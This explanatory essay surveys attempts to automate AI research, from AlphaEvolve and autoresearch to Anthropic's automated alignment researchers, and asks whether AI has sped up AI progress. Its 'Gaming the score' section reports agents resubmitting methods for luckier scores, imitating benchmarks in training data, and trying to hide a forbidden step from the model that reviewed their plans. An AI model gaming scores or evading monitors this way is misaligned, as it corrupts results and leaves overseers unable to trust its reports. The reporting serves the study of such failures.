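Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, which runs each new version and returns one or more numbers (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). AlphaEvolve stores the scored programs in a database and gives some of the better ones to a language model to improve. The original system used a fast model to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce better ideas. New programs are run on small, easy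 tests first and go on to more demanding ones only if they do well.

Evolving a program that searches for the answer to a hard maths problem often works better than evolving the answer itself. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues used this approach on many of the 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Each search program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. A single call to a language model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates.

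AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's 1969 method twice. Novikov and colleagues report that, on a set of more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. For problems like these, the score is very close to the real goal, since a mathematician can check a proposed construction directly.

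Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the company's announcement, lists savings in Google's own computing.

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Reported result |
|---|---|
| The rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average |
| A matrix multiplication routine used in training Gemini | Routine 23% faster, total training time 1% shorter |
| FlashAttention, a routine used in many language models | Up to 32.5% faster |

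According to VentureBeat, AlphaEvolve developed the scheduling rule using a simulator. Google then used the rule in its data centres for more than a year. The 0.7% saving comes from that use, so the rule has passed a test independent of the simulator. Google has not published the data behind the figure.

The Gemini result shows that a large gain on one number can produce a much smaller gain in the whole system. The routine became 23% faster but shortened training by only 1%, so it must have taken up only about 5% of the training time. Even an infinitely fast version would save no more than that 5%. If training compute grows about fourfold a year, as Epoch AI expects, a 1% saving equals less than three days of growth. Google would need to keep finding such savings to speed up progress noticeably.

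*AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind's one-year update on the system, describes it as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for managing a cache (a store of frequently used data) in two days, work that had previously taken people months. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The gain in Gemini's training was only 1%, and one likely reason for the difference is that Google's engineers had already optimised that training heavily.

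### The work of writing the evaluator

AlphaEvolve sometimes found loopholes in its evaluators. Georgiev and colleagues describe evaluators that were supposed to check a condition everywhere, such as that a function is never negative, but checked it only at selected points, so a function that dipped below zero between those points would pass. They concluded that the evaluator's design strongly affects the quality of the results. In some cases, a graded score also worked better than a count. When the task was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other, a score based on the distances between them led to faster progress than counting the pairs that touched.

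Expert advice also mattered. In one problem, the aim was to remove as many points as possible from a q × q grid while preserving a certain property. Without hints, AlphaEvolve removed a number of points proportional to q log q. When the researchers told it that removing about q^1.5 points was possible, without saying how, it found ways to remove that many. Ignoring constant factors, that is about ten times as many points when q is near 10,000.

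Reports differ on how much human work is needed. Georgiev and colleagues usually took a few hours at most to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before the system produced valid solutions. The choice of problems may explain the difference. Most of Georgiev and colleagues' 67 problems came with a quantity to maximise or minimise, while the experts in the other study first had to work out what they wanted to measure.

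Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve was best at getting results that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new ideas.

### Autoresearch

By March 2026, Karpathy had applied the loop to AI research with *autoresearch*, a system in which an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. Under the rules techntrek (2026) describes, the agent may edit only one file, which contains the network's design and the training procedure, and cannot change the data loading or evaluation code. Each trial trains the model for exactly five minutes, which allows about 12 trials an hour, or 100 overnight.

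The score is *bits per byte* on held-out text, a measure of prediction error that does not depend on how the model splits text into tokens. Suppose one model divides a 400-byte passage into 100 tokens, with a loss of 2.0 nats on each, and another divides it into 80 longer tokens, with a loss of 2.4 nats on each. The second model has a higher loss per token but a lower total loss, 192 nats instead of 200. Converting to bits and dividing by 400 gives 0.72 for the first model and 0.69 for the second, so the score correctly ranks the second as better. If the score were loss per token, an agent could appear to make progress just by using shorter tokens.

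The agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training (Fortune, 2026). Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. This is a better check than the agent's own score, because the agent had not tuned its changes on the larger model. The gain averages about half a percent per change, and the larger model was still fairly small, so the result does not show how much the same changes would help a commercial developer.

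The five-minute limit leads an agent to reject changes that slow learning at first but give a better model in the end, as longer answers and larger batches did in Khatri and colleagues' RL experiments. A laboratory could choose a longer limit, but would get fewer trials for the same money. The agent also looks for whatever works best in five minutes on one particular GPU, so its discoveries are not meant to carry over to other machines, as the blogger adlrocha points out in *Auto-research*.

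### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

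Because the task stayed the same, this is good evidence that the models improved greatly at optimising code, but poor evidence of how much faster AI companies can train their models. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and cautions against reading it as a real training speed-up. In Greenblatt's trial, agents made only modest progress on something experts had already optimised.

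### Automated alignment researchers

A more ambitious test gives agents a research problem instead of a program to speed up. In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude agents studied how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the fraction a method closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would score 50%.

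Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August. It used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to develop training methods for reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train a small model.

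For each problem, the agents optimised a single score based on three to five public benchmarks. On each benchmark, the researchers scored a method by the share of the gap it closed between the original model's score and a perfect score. They then took the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards balanced improvement. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on each of two others scores 21%, whereas the ordinary average would be 37%. A method that achieves nothing on one benchmark scores zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

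The score rose on all ten problems, and several independent checks supported the gains:

- On a benchmark the agents had never seen, the top-scoring method beat the original model on all ten problems.
- In Petri, an audit in which simulated conversations try to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better in almost every comparison.
- The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

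When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise. Using several different proxies at once seems to have been important, presumably because a trick that raises the score on one is less likely to raise the scores on the others.

### How the agents compared with people

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

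This comparison heavily favours the agents. They could test and revise their methods, while the humans had to submit an idea without trying it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods. Even if they were all equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. On three of the problems, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, which a few rounds of testing might have fixed. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence that agents can search many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour in model costs, and that people can then refine the best ones. They do not treat it as a direct comparison between agents and humans.

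A more informative experiment compared 30 new runs started from human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that the agents did not need human guidance on these problems, but the published literature may already have given them enough. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were variations on one known approach, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents were good at finding effective versions of existing methods, which is valuable but does not show that they could invent a new field of research.

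### Gaming the score

A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. In ten, it created training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to hide a forbidden step from the model that reviewed its plans. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well.

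The precautions probably reduced cheating, since the agents never saw the test questions, a separate program did the scoring, and another model had to approve their code before it ran. But the 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents, also confirmed the suspected cases. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents did not try hard to avoid detection and that a system that did could manipulate the evaluation.

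The team also tried the approach on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on it. With the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. But in this experiment the agent was optimising the Petri score, so it was no longer an independent measure.

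### Which parts of AI research are easy to check

All these projects had a score that a computer could calculate. In the Redwood Research essay describing his software trials, Greenblatt argues that most current AI research is different and usually needs expensive experiments, or good judgement in choosing ideas, setting up tests and interpreting the results.

| Part of AI research | How easy it is to check |
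|---|---|
| Writing a faster version of a precisely specified experiment | Easy: compare its results with the slow version at small scale |
| Building well-specified internal tools | Mostly easy |
| Testing prompts and agent set-ups | Easy if there is a good, cheap benchmark |
| Optimising a full-scale training run | Expensive: some effects appear only at full scale |
| Building RL environments and collecting data | Unclear: flaws can be hard to notice |
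| Choosing ideas and interpreting results | Needs judgement |

Greenblatt expects that even very strong performance on the easy parts would speed up research only moderately, because companies would soon have to wait for the rest. Agents' judgement is also improving more slowly than their ability to carry out long tasks. One possible reason he gives is that judgement outside heavily trained fields comes mostly from pre-training, which he estimates is improving two to three times more slowly than AI overall.

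Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement. It collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked several models what they would do next. Another model, which could see how the work had turned out, judged whether each suggestion was better than the human's choice. It preferred the best model's suggestions 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researchers had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are getting better at avoiding known mistakes, but the test does not show that they would choose better than people across a whole project.

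Greenblatt and Anthropic both doubt that excellent judgement is necessary for a large speed-up. Greenblatt believes that much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting work, so systems like very fast engineers with mediocre judgement could help a lot while people supply the ideas. Anthropic similarly argues that breakthroughs are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Extreme ability at easily checked tasks might also substitute for judgement. Greenblatt imagines AI that does such work a trillion times faster and more cheaply than people. It could probably find some way to speed up research enormously, perhaps by running vast numbers of small experiments. After seeing the recent software results, he raised his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

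### When each test takes a week

The loop slows as models become more capable, because testing them requires longer tasks. Suppose a developer wants to test whether a training change makes a model better at tasks that take a week. Running many tasks in parallel makes the result more reliable, but it still takes a week. An agent that learns from each result before choosing its next experiment can run 288 five-minute trials in a day, but only 52 week-long trials in a year. The developer must either accept this pace or find a quick proxy that predicts the slow result.

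Two kinds of research largely avoid the problem. When the aim is to make a program faster without changing what it computes, nobody has to measure the model's capability again. In pre-training, prediction error is a good proxy that can be measured quickly, as long as the data stays the same. Most of the clearest successes in AI research, including AlphaEvolve's faster routine for Gemini, Anthropic's training-code task and autoresearch, are of one of these two kinds. They therefore provide little evidence of how fast agents could improve research on long, open-ended tasks.

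Chen and colleagues expect the same difficulty in safety research, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. They suggest training models to predict whether an experiment will succeed, so that researchers run only the most promising ones. Some evidence suggests this could work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. But the prediction would be another proxy, and an agent might learn to propose ideas that score well on it.

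### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol.

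The agents in Chen and colleagues' study ran on the same Claude model, but people had already turned the research question into a score, and the agents searched for ways to raise it. In the case studies, the agents also had to decide what would count as a convincing answer. This suggests that they lacked judgement rather than programming ability. However, two questions are a very small sample, and authors may judge someone else's answer harshly when they have worked on the question themselves.

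*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on hard-to-supervise tasks could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Scoring the research prevents this only if the score reflects the errors that matter.

### Whether progress has sped up

AI companies report a rapid rise in the share of research work done by AI. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview, a model then in internal use, had increased their output about fourfold. Anthropic thinks the eightfold and fourfold figures both overstate the real productivity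 gain, since lines of code measure quantity and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

In September 2026 Anthropic published another measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" under human supervision. This rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, as rated by Anthropic's own models. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to intervene in more than half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

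These figures measure how much work AI does, not how fast AI improves. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger because Claude also helps with work it does not lead, but reviewing its output takes time. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck, and experiments still wait for computing power.

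Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. Cunningham and colleagues judge that the feedback loops from AI into AI research are not yet strong enough to produce such an acceleration. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, also sees no sign of one, and reads the models' results on real research tasks from OpenAI as flat. Epoch AI's capabilities index kept rising at a roughly steady rate while AI took over most of the coding at Anthropic, which also suggests no acceleration.

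The length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. This is the main evidence on the other side, but Anthropic's own examples do not fit an explanation based on automated research. Its models went from four-minute tasks in March 2024 to tasks of an hour and a half a year later, a 22-fold increase. Over the following year, when Claude was writing far more of the company's code, they reached 12 hours, an 8-fold increase. These are only three models, and the first may have been unusually weak for its time. Still, most of the first year's improvement came before Claude wrote more than a few percent of the code, so automation is unlikely to have caused it.

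A modest acceleration could be hidden in these figures. Progress might have slowed without AI's help as each gain took more resources, so a steady trend could already include a contribution from automation. Benchmarks cannot show whether this happened. Chan and colleagues note that existing benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and leave out work such as choosing research ideas. They recommend that companies also track how researchers spend their time, how spending is split between people and computing, and how often AI errors get past review. They also propose randomised trials comparing research done with and without AI, which would come closest to measuring the speed-up directly but would take much more effort than another benchmark.
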